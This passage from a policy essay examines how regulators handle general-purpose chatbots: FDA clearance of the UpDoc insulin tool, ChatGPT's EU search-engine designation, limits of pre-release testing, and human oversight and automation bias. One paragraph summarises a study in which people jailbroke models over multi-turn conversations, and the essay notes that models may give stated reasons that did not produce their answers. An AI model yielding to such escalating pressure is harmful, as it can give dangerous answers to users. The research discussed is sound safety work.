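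UpDoc's purpose is narrow. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the dose adjustment rule. The patient reports readings by voice, text or a connected sensor, and the software calculates the next instruction from the clinician's settings. UpDoc is prescription-only, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. The company submitted usability studies and software documentation, but the clearance involved no clinical trial. UpDoc could handle the man's question about his evening insulin, and the clinician's safety instructions might cover his night sweats, but it would not write to his insurer.

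Sources disagree about whether UpDoc is a generative AI device. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that the company announced the clearance in June 2026, calling it the first for medical software that lets patients converse with a large language model. The same month, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive the same thing after the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices in August.

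The FDA's records resolve most of the conflict. The decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and it requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The agency's 2024 paper defines a generative device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". A language model that only collects readings and passes on instructions arguably falls outside that definition, especially since patients can also enter readings by hand. So the FDA has cleared a dosing calculator with a conversational front end but, on this evidence, has not authorised any device whose medical advice comes from a generative model.

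*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, gives much the same interpretation of the records. In June, Innolitics was unsure whether the company's announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one. The FDA's public list of AI devices can't settle the question, because the agency compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in its summaries and is still exploring ways to label devices that contain language models.

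UpDoc's developers put its medical function, the dose calculation, in a separate component that the FDA could examine without judging everything a language model might write. Innolitics notes that the remaining risk is the conversational part passing the wrong facts to the calculator, for example by mishearing a blood sugar reading. That is much easier to test than open-ended medical advice.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

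EU officials approached ChatGPT through a different function, search. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" under the DSA, the first such designation for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

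OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties under the Digital Services Act, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover (EMARKETER, *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*).

The DSA's definition of a search engine covers services on which people can search the whole web, at least in principle. Vermeulen and Lemoine argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would meet this definition once it gained access to the web. OpenAI has since built search into ChatGPT, and users can make it their browser's default search engine. In its transparency reports, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*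 reported in February that the Commission was aiming for a decision in the first quarter of 2026, but the Commission still took longer than that.

Chat without search is harder to classify. If a user asks for a bedtime story or the meaning of night sweats, ChatGPT may answer without consulting a website, which doesn't look like searching in the ordinary sense. The DSA's other category for very large services, the online platform, fits no better, because it covers only services that spread their users' content to the public. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that its decision does not appear to separate the functions.

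They compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking, not its messaging. The precedent seems to show that a service can be designated even if one part of it doesn't fit the category, but it also suggests that the extra duties may not apply to that part. The boundary is fairly clear in Snapchat because users know whether they are posting publicly or sending a private message. In ChatGPT, the software often determines for each message whether to search the web, so if the same boundary were used, the stricter rules could apply to one answer but not the next.

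There are two ways to avoid that result. The DSA requires a designated company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting chat as a related system. The Commission's reasoning also suggests broad coverage. According to EMARKETER, the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine because it can respond to users' questions, including by searching the web, so search is only one of the ways it answers. How far the duties extend to chat will become clearer once the Commission starts supervising compliance.

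### Flexible categories or partial views

The designation is good evidence that existing categories can cover chatbots. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a law firm's commentary, interprets it as showing that the Commission is willing to extend the framework to new kinds of service. The search engine category has also proved useful outside the DSA. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision made chatbots that can search the web eligible for Google's search data, provided they count as search engines under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies. In the United States, the intended-use rule could arguably cover ChatGPT Health without being changed.

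A critic can reply that the Commission sees ChatGPT as a search engine, the FDA might see it as a diagnostic tool, and no regulator examines the whole product. The strength of this objection depends on what the law lets a regulator examine after a product has entered its category. Under the DSA, ChatGPT's search function may allow the Commission to examine the rest of the product too. If the Commission reads "related systems" broadly, it can examine almost everything ChatGPT does, including conversations that involve no search.

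US device law gives the FDA less discretion. When a product has several functions, the agency regulates the medical one and may consider the others only for their effect on it. This rule depends on the functions being separable, as they are in a watch that checks heart rhythm and also plays music. A chatbot has no separate medical component for the agency to isolate, unless its developer builds one, as UpDoc did.

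Even if the FDA declared ChatGPT Health a device, the agency would still need a way to review it. The 510(k) route requires an existing device with the same intended use, and no authorised device is meant to answer whatever health question a person might have. Even if the intended use did match, a generative product would probably raise new safety questions, according to the FDA's 2024 paper. The agency could use its routes for novel or high-risk devices, but it would still have to know the limits of the product's intended use before deciding what evidence to demand. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, describe a similar problem with emotional support, where people's everyday use of chatbots complicates the notion of intended use.

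### What gaps and double coverage look like

UpDoc's software is narrower and more predictable than ChatGPT, but it carries more regulatory duties. The FDA has reviewed the software, and the company has to report adverse events and follow the agency's quality rules. If the man instead asks ChatGPT his question about insulin and it suggests a dangerous dose, none of those duties apply as long as the FDA doesn't regulate general chatbots as devices.

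Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative tasks. A company can avoid the cost of a specialist product by offering a general one with a disclaimer, which weakens the case for relying on specialist products to restore the old procedures.

The appeal letter falls into a different gap. Licensing rules for lawyers were written for people. A state could try to apply them to a chatbot company, but nobody routinely checks what the chatbot drafts. The insurance department oversees how the insurer handles the appeal but has no particular reason to ask who wrote the letter. Several states have passed laws for companion chatbots, but those laws concern social and emotional relationships and would not cover questions about insulin or insurance.

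A single chatbot answer can fall under two sets of rules. The FDA regulates devices and the states regulate the practice of medicine, so software that does a doctor's work may fall under both. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over such devices and expect confusion between regulators. A company might get federal authorisation for a chatbot that diagnoses patients and then find that a state reserves diagnosis for licensed people. McGuireWoods expects such state laws to help keep clinical AI in a supporting role.

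In the EU, if ChatGPT searches the web to answer a user's question about insulin, the answer could concern the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, and a data protection authority because it uses health data. If the product counted as a medical device, national device authorities would also be involved. These regulators could make conflicting demands. A data protection authority might want the chatbot to keep as little of the user's medical history as possible, while a device regulator might want it to remember the user's diagnosis and usual dose. Careful coordination could settle such a conflict, but someone would have to be responsible for coordinating the regulators.

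The Congressional Research Service reports that some people want to regulate generative AI in medicine as a form of intelligence closer to a health care provider than to a device. That might resolve the overlap between federal and state rules, and it would suit open-ended medical advice better than a list of intended uses does. But a licence modelled on a doctor's would not cover the man's appeal letter, which would still fall to another regulator.

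## Testing before release

Regulators usually want test results before a product goes on sale. The FDA expects device makers to show that their products are safe and effective, and the EU AI Act will require providers to test high-risk systems against measures suited to each system's purpose. Developers of narrow AI can do this well because they can test a system on a sample of the cases it will later handle.

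### Why testing works for the bank

The bank's scoring model accepts a fixed set of inputs, each with a known range. Before training, the developers set aside, say, 10,000 old loans. They later run the trained model on those loans and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did. Each borrower either repaid or defaulted, so two independent testers will get the same error rate.

The testers can also calculate that rate for each group. Suppose the model would have refused 8% of the women who went on to repay and 12% of such men. A regulator can set a limit on that gap, and the bank can adjust the model until the gap is within the limit. The result remains useful as long as new applicants resemble the old ones, which the bank can check because it sees who applies.

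### What an open-ended context removes

Someone testing a chatbot has no sample that represents future use. Old conversations show what people did with an earlier version, and users keep finding new tasks. The most serious cases are also rare. A random sample of three thousand conversations might not include a single person who has just taken an overdose. A tester can write such cases on purpose, but the results then show how the chatbot handles an overdose as the tester imagined it and can't be used to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

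Free text also lacks an agreed standard of correctness. According to an FDA summary of a meeting of outside advisers, Dr Badano, an agency scientist, compared three ways of grading a generative model's writing. Testers can use a standard set of questions, which allows comparison on a large scale, but a model may do well on that set and worse elsewhere. They can have experts read the answers, which is slow, expensive and subjective. Or they can have another model grade the answers, but someone has to supervise that model. Badano's team was working on summaries of radiology scans, where a grader can at least check the facts against the scan, but there is no equivalent check for advice about who keeps the house in a divorce.

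To measure error rates by group, the tester needs to know which group each user belongs to and whether each answer was an error, and often knows neither. One substitute is to send the same question twice, changing only the user's name or dialect, and compare the answers. Some differences are appropriate. A woman who asks about an acne drug that causes birth defects should get a different answer from a man. The tester therefore has to judge which differences are unfair separately for each kind of question.

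### Fairness across every use

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that the technical definitions of fairness developed for narrow systems are intractable for general-purpose language models, even if a tester picks only one non-trivial measure. Group fairness, for example, requires some rate to be equal across groups, such as the share of applicants approved or the share of good borrowers refused.

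One argument from Anthis and colleagues concerns "fairness through unawareness", which means keeping sensitive facts such as race or sex away from the model. A bank can delete a column from its table, but a language model learns from unstructured text in which such facts are everywhere, and outsiders know little about what that text contained. They also argue that fairness requirements differ across populations and uses, so a model that satisfies one can violate another. Finally, they point out that fairness "does not compose". Developers build products by combining several models, and the combination can fail a fairness test that each model passes on its own.

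*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) offers a partial answer. It describes how to achieve group fairness in closed models, whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect, by correcting their outputs afterwards. A bank that scored applicants with a chatbot could use this method because it knows the applicants and the decision. But the bank would then be using the chatbot much like narrow AI, with a fixed task and population. The two papers are therefore compatible. A deployer with a defined decision to make can still test for fairness, and Anthis and colleagues have good reasons to doubt that a provider could run one such test for every use.

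### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Even a perfect sample would leave a problem of scale. If a company runs *n* independent test conversations and the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that none fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When none fails, statisticians usually set the upper bound on *p* at the value where this probability drops to 5%. For large *n*, that bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3.

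After 3,000 tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a bank with 10,000 applicants a year could have up to ten failures a year. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had one conversation of the kind tested, up to 1.2 million of those conversations could fail.

The true rate may be far lower, since 3/*n* is the worst rate reasonably consistent with the evidence. To show that no more than 12 of the 1.2 billion conversations would fail, the company would need about 300 million tests without a failure. Software could generate that many, but something would also have to grade them reliably enough to notice one bad answer in a hundred million. The bound also assumes that the company drew its tests at random from the conversations people will have, and running more tests does not make them representative.

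### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Companies usually publish the share of questions a model answers correctly on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined how much that figure leaves out. Its test consists of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants that require the same skill. A family stayed in the test only if at least three out of four people solved the original.

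The researchers, all at Google, asked each of 18 models every question six times. They used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked the four questions in a family four times each.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
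| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

A model that was right 98% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would answer correctly sixteen times in a row only 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better because it tends to fail on the same few questions every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. A tester who asks each question once can find the consistent errors but may miss the intermittent ones, which might not appear until the tenth attempt.

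Small changes in a question also affected whether models got it right. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed just one of them. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which drew 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A tester who picked one of those three would have concluded that most of the models could do the task.

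The results are weak evidence of how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had already defeated at least one model. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and errors such as miscounting mugs are harmless. People also made mistakes: a single person got 90.8% of the original questions right, and the researchers did not ask anyone to answer the same question four times. The test does establish that a score on one try is a poor guide to consistency, even for the best models and on questions with a clear right answer.

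### From one turn to two hundred

Each question in *Humanity's First Exam* is a separate conversation with a single turn (one user message and one reply). If each turn had an independent 0.1% chance of producing a harmful reply, a company that tested only opening messages would report a rate of 0.1%, but a conversation of 200 turns would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of containing at least one harmful reply.

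Each reply depends on the earlier turns because the model reads them before writing it. If the model accepts a false claim in turn 12, it may build on that claim for the rest of the conversation. The user's influence also accumulates, for example when they rephrase a request until the chatbot agrees to it. If the chance of a harmful reply rose steadily from 0.1% in the first turn to 0.5% in the last turn of a 200-turn conversation, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be about 45%, compared with 18% if it stayed at 0.1% per turn.

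Dependence can also lower the figure. Someone who spends 200 turns on cake recipes runs almost no risk, while someone who talks about suicide may run a high risk in every turn. Harmful replies would then cluster in fewer conversations. The 18% figure therefore shows how quickly small risks add up, but it is neither a forecast nor an upper limit. Finding the real figure requires testing long conversations.

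Experiments suggest that models can perform much worse in conversations of several turns than on a single prompt. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) used tasks that models did well when given the whole instruction at once, but revealed the instruction piece by piece. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models often produced a speculative solution too early and then relied on it.

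In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Nathaniel Li and colleagues, 2024), people tried to talk models into giving harmful answers over several turns. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had stopped all but a few per cent of automated single-message attacks. Human ingenuity may explain part of that gap, since the comparison changed both the attacker and the number of turns. Companies have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

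Tests of long conversations are also harder to design. A tester can write opening messages in advance, but each later message has to respond to the chatbot's last reply. Testers therefore need people or a second model to play the user. If they use a model, they also need evidence that it behaves as a frightened or lonely person would.

### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, outlines a possible replacement for older testing methods. Its central admission is that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Regulators have traditionally relied on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the agency accepts that the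 range may now be too large to sample practically.

The FDA starts by rating each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The higher a function ranks on both, the more evidence the agency might want.

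Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the agency's examples, in which suggesting hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the device only supplies words. Among devices that act by themselves, one that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

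Several details of the grid suit chatbots well. A directive answer is still directive if it adds "talk to your doctor." Functions for patients may rank higher than functions for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also judge a conversation by the course it could realistically take, since one that begins with general information may end with instructions, as it did when the man in Ohio asked about his night sweats and then about his insulin.

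### Testing a device as if it were a doctor

The FDA calls the second part of its approach competency-based evaluation. Medical schools and licensing boards test a doctor's knowledge and judgement on a selection of cases, supervise her for some years and then infer that she can handle cases they didn't test. The agency is considering whether it could assess generative devices in a similar way. It would test the finished product that patients use, not just the underlying model.

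The first stage is benchmarking, or running many standard tests without real patients. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk.

| Group | Element | What a tester might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Whether the device sends a patient to emergency care soon enough, but not needlessly |
| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Whether trickery, emotional pressure or a long conversation draws it outside that purpose |
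| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines and dangerous drug combinations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses that depend on weight or kidney function |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy and no coercion |
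| Generalisability | Reliability | The same advice on repeated runs and after rewording |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Differences by dialect, accent, literacy or demographic group |
| Agentic conduct | Acting safely | Noticing errors in other software, and asking a human before an irreversible step |

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would examine how the device performs in circumstances closer to real care. The FDA describes five forms of it, in order of increasing rigour:

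1. Developers run the device on stored questions and records from real patients.
2. A hospital runs it alongside normal care and records its answers, but hides them from the people giving that care.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to it.
4. Clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients who use it, in some cases in a randomised trial.

Together, these proposals offer a substitute for each part of conventional testing that open-ended use removes. Testers would replace the representative sample with selected cases and simulated patients. Where no single answer is correct, they could compare the device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with "a median clinician in practice". They would look for unfairness by comparing results across patient groups. Another model could do some of the grading, provided it was independent of both the device's maker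 and the underlying model's developer.

The list of elements also reflects the findings of the experiments above by including repeated runs, paraphrases and long conversations, which a conventional accuracy test would leave out. A device maker would still need many tests to detect rare failures. The agency is asking how large clinical samples should be, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

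### What commenters objected to

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea of a grid but objects to how the agency has drawn it. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose models, wants objective criteria for deciding where a function belongs. Without them, two companies could classify similar products differently. The Chamber also warns that if a small move on the grid greatly increases a company's duties, companies will design their products around the boundary, as some already do under the existing rules.

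The Chamber also rejects the word "competency". It wants companies to test a device on the specific tasks it is meant to perform, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to report where it works and where it does not. It thinks a broad finding of competence would suggest a human-like ability the device lacks. Many of the FDA's ten elements are already specific tasks, so the disagreement is partly about wording. The difference matters when someone has to decide whether good results on tested tasks justify trusting the device on untested ones.

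A device maker normally decides what its product must do, derives pass marks from those requirements and then tests against them. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA discusses the standards a generative device should meet but does not explain how its maker should set the requirements. Lenz argues that this question should come before any discussion of risk or test methods. She is right, because a company cannot derive a pass mark for its chatbot until it can specify what the chatbot is for.

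People also disagree about who should do the testing. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the companies that make these devices to be responsible for their performance, and consider them best placed to evaluate it. These companies have the best access to their own products, but also the strongest interest in a good result. Independent examiners would lack that interest, but AdvaMed, a trade association for device companies, argued in an earlier consultation that outside laboratories might not understand a product's context well enough to judge it (reported by RAPS).

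The FDA also expressly leaves open whether it already has the legal powers it would need. Lenz thinks the pre-release tests would fit within existing procedures but that some of the monitoring ideas may require new powers. Modelling the tests on medical licensing, which the states handle, may also deepen the doubts Law360 reported about the agency's authority.

None of this will apply soon. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance years later. Covington also notes that the FDA does not explain how the grid relates to its three existing classes of device, or which generative functions count as devices. Unless the FDA decides that a general chatbot is a device, the provider will not have to pass any of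 these tests.

### Competence without a profession

Licensing exams work for doctors partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can work out a difficult diagnosis can almost certainly count the tablets in a photograph, so medical boards don't need to test counting. Kelly and colleagues found that this inference is unsafe for models. Across 19 kinds of task, models tended to do worst on the ones people found easiest (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, whereas models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures. The researchers had written the questions to make models fail, which may exaggerate the contrast. Even so, examiners who want to infer a model's competence from a selection of cases would have to choose cases that expose its weaknesses, and a human licensing exam is a poor guide to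 those weaknesses.

That difficulty is probably manageable in medicine. Examiners can add image questions, repeat each test a thousand times and update the set as new weaknesses appear, none of which is practical with a human candidate. Medicine also has written guidelines, a recognised range of tasks and many qualified people to serve as judges. Law and accountancy have most of these too, so regulators could develop similar examinations for products that give legal or tax advice.

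Separate examinations for each profession would not cover answers that draw on more than one. A chatbot could pass the examinations in both medicine and law and still write the man in Ohio an appeal letter based on its mistaken guess about his night sweats. Examiners could add some cases that combine professions, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of professions.

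Many chatbot conversations fall outside any profession. A user may want to know whether to forgive her sister, or may just want company after work. Therapists and clergy deal with some of this, but most people turn to friends, and no panel can establish how a median friend would answer, so the FDA's method has no standard of comparison for these uses. Its elements on medical knowledge and calculation have no equivalent here, and testing whether a product stays within its purpose is meaningless when the product is meant for any purpose.

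Some of the other elements would still apply. A tester could check whether any chatbot recognises an emergency, admits uncertainty, avoids coercive language and gives consistent answers to people who write in different dialects. A regulator could require these checks without first deciding what the chatbot is for. They would rule out some dangerous products, but they would not show whether the chatbot's advice about the sister was good.

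## Assigning human oversight

No test can cover everything a chatbot will do, so most frameworks also rely on a person to read its output before anyone acts on it. With narrow AI, that person and the software do different jobs. A bank's loan officer, for example, considers whether the model's estimate fits what she knows about the applicant, rather than recalculating it, and makes a decision she can be asked to defend.

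### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The Act makes this arrangement a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026, which requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

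The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

This oversight depends on a deployer, and people using a chatbot at home don't have one. The definition of a deployer in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* excludes anyone using a system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 2(10) separately exempts such users from a deployer's obligations. The exemption is sensible, since a woman who asks a chatbot about her rash shouldn't be fined for failing to supervise it. But it leaves her as the user, the person affected and the only overseer. She knows her own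 life better than any loan officer would, but she probably can't tell a good answer about skin disease or divorce law from a bad one. Safeguards that the provider builds in under Article 14 could help her, but they are required only for high-risk systems, and most uses at home are not on the Act's high-risk list.

### Why Relins and Birks call human review incoherent

Relins and Birks make the most developed argument against relying on human review. They wrote about policing in July 2026 but expect the same failure in other public services. They start from four safety properties that governance frameworks emphasise. To build a narrow system, developers have to do much of the work that each property requires.

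| Property | Narrow system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Developers define a correct output and count the errors | Open-ended answers have no agreed standard, and a summary can mislead although every sentence in it is true |
| Bias | Testers compare error rates between groups | Bias can lie in wording, such as calling one group "aggressive" and another "distressed" |
| Explainability | Testers vary each input and see how the score changes | The model writes plausible reasons that may not be what produced its answer |
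| Accountability | A score marks where the software's part ends and the official's begins | The model does the analysis itself, so there is no clear boundary |

A police force that puts a general-purpose model to a new use by writing a prompt can skip all of that work. Safety then becomes optional, and much of the burden of ensuring it falls on whoever reviews the output.

Relins and Birks argue that this reviewer has an impossible job. Suppose an analyst receives a chatbot's six-page assessment of the risk to a child, drawn from forty documents. To find a mistake in it, she must either already know the correct analysis, in which case she didn't need the chatbot, or work it out from the documents, which takes the time the chatbot was meant to save. A police force can therefore have the productivity gain or meaningful oversight, but not both. The chatbot's stated reasons are little help because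 they come from the same process as the assessment and may be wrong in the same way.

Many frameworks reserve careful review for high-stakes uses. Relins and Birks doubt that officials can identify these uses in advance. For example, summarizing an incident looks like clerical work, but a supervisor may later rely on the summary to decide whether a child needs protection.

### When checking costs less than doing the work

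Checking an analysis often takes less effort than producing it, contrary to the argument's assumption that the two take about the same. A doctor who reviews notes of her own consultation knows what the patient said, and the software saves her typing rather than thinking. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

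Citations can also make checking faster and more accurate. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the creditor asks to win because the debtor hasn't responded. Court staff must check each file, about 55 pages on average, against a list of legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that recommends an answer on each requirement and highlights the passages supporting it. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. An organisation therefore doesn't have to choose between speed and scrutiny, at least for tasks with a fixed list of things to look for.

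Some outputs can be checked automatically, for example by running tests on code. Relins and Birks argue that code that passes its tests is often still unfit for use, so tests reduce human checking only for what they measure. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a review of AI in software engineering, found that simple boilerplate needs little checking but that reviewing more complex work can take more effort than the AI saved.

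Their argument is strongest when the error is an omission. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. *For the record* gives the same warning about human reviewers, who must recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is in front of them. A list of requirements helps by showing reviewers what should be there, but the analyst with the six-page assessment has no such list.

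| Task | What an adequate check requires | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of a meeting the reviewer attended | Comparing them with memory | Mostly not |
| Checking a file against set requirements | Opening the cited passages, and searching when something seems missing | Mostly not |
| Code with a precise specification | Running tests | Not for what the tests cover |
| Summary of documents the reviewer hasn't read | Reading the documents | Largely, because of omissions |
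| Assessment of risk or credibility | Forming an independent judgement | Yes |

Overseeing AI-drafted replies to patients may be harder than it looks. A Dartmouth team analysed 146,000 messages between patients and their primary care doctors, and found that editing an AI draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch (Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*). The drafts added errors and irrelevant detail, and often left out the follow-up question a doctor would have asked. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of such drafts and found inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

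A reviewer can also save effort by reading only part of the output, if she has some basis for choosing which part. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), the user of a tool that gives no indication of its confidence must check 100% of its output. Requiring citations and stated confidence reduced this share to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also verify its own work reduced the share to 44%, but that was the only set-up to exceed the tolerance.

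Random sampling lets a hospital estimate how often its AI drafts contain errors. During a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used AI to draft 7,545 clinic notes and formally rated 356 of them (4.7%) for errors. Checking a sample like that doesn't protect the patients whose notes fall outside it, so sampling can replace full review only where someone can easily correct a mistake later.

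### Whether professionals catch errors

Even when checking takes little effort, people may not do it well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who saw the original advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of that gap may come from the first group receiving less good advice, rather than from the bad advice misleading them.

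A later trial suggests that a better interface can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light helps only when the other models don't make the same error.

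Doctors can also make fewer errors with AI help even if they rarely catch its mistakes, as long as most of its advice is good. In O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. One cardiologist assessed each case with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system, and another assessed it without. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the others. The cardiologists noticed a likely significant fabrication by AMIE in 6.5% of cases, but the trial can't show how many they missed because nobody had planted errors. The lower error rate is a reason to use the system, but it doesn't make the doctor an effective safeguard against the system's mistakes.

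Relins and Birks contrast this with narrow AI, for which they think oversight is workable. An experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* casts doubt on that. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested categories that they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40. On those, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The task was very narrow, since the output was a single category. But the radiologists were examining the same image for the same purpose as the supposed software, whereas a loan officer adds facts that the model lacks. Effective oversight seems to depend on the reviewer contributing something different, which is less likely with a general-purpose model because it can take over more of the reviewer's job.

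### Whether lay users catch errors

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, which could mean checking only one reply in fifty.

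Experiments are less reassuring. For *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) had people solve reasoning problems with a ChatGPT window open beside them, and arranged for some of its answers to be wrong. Using ChatGPT was optional, and people consulted it more than half the time, Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton. Across 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials, people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with working alone, and wrong advice lowered it by 15.

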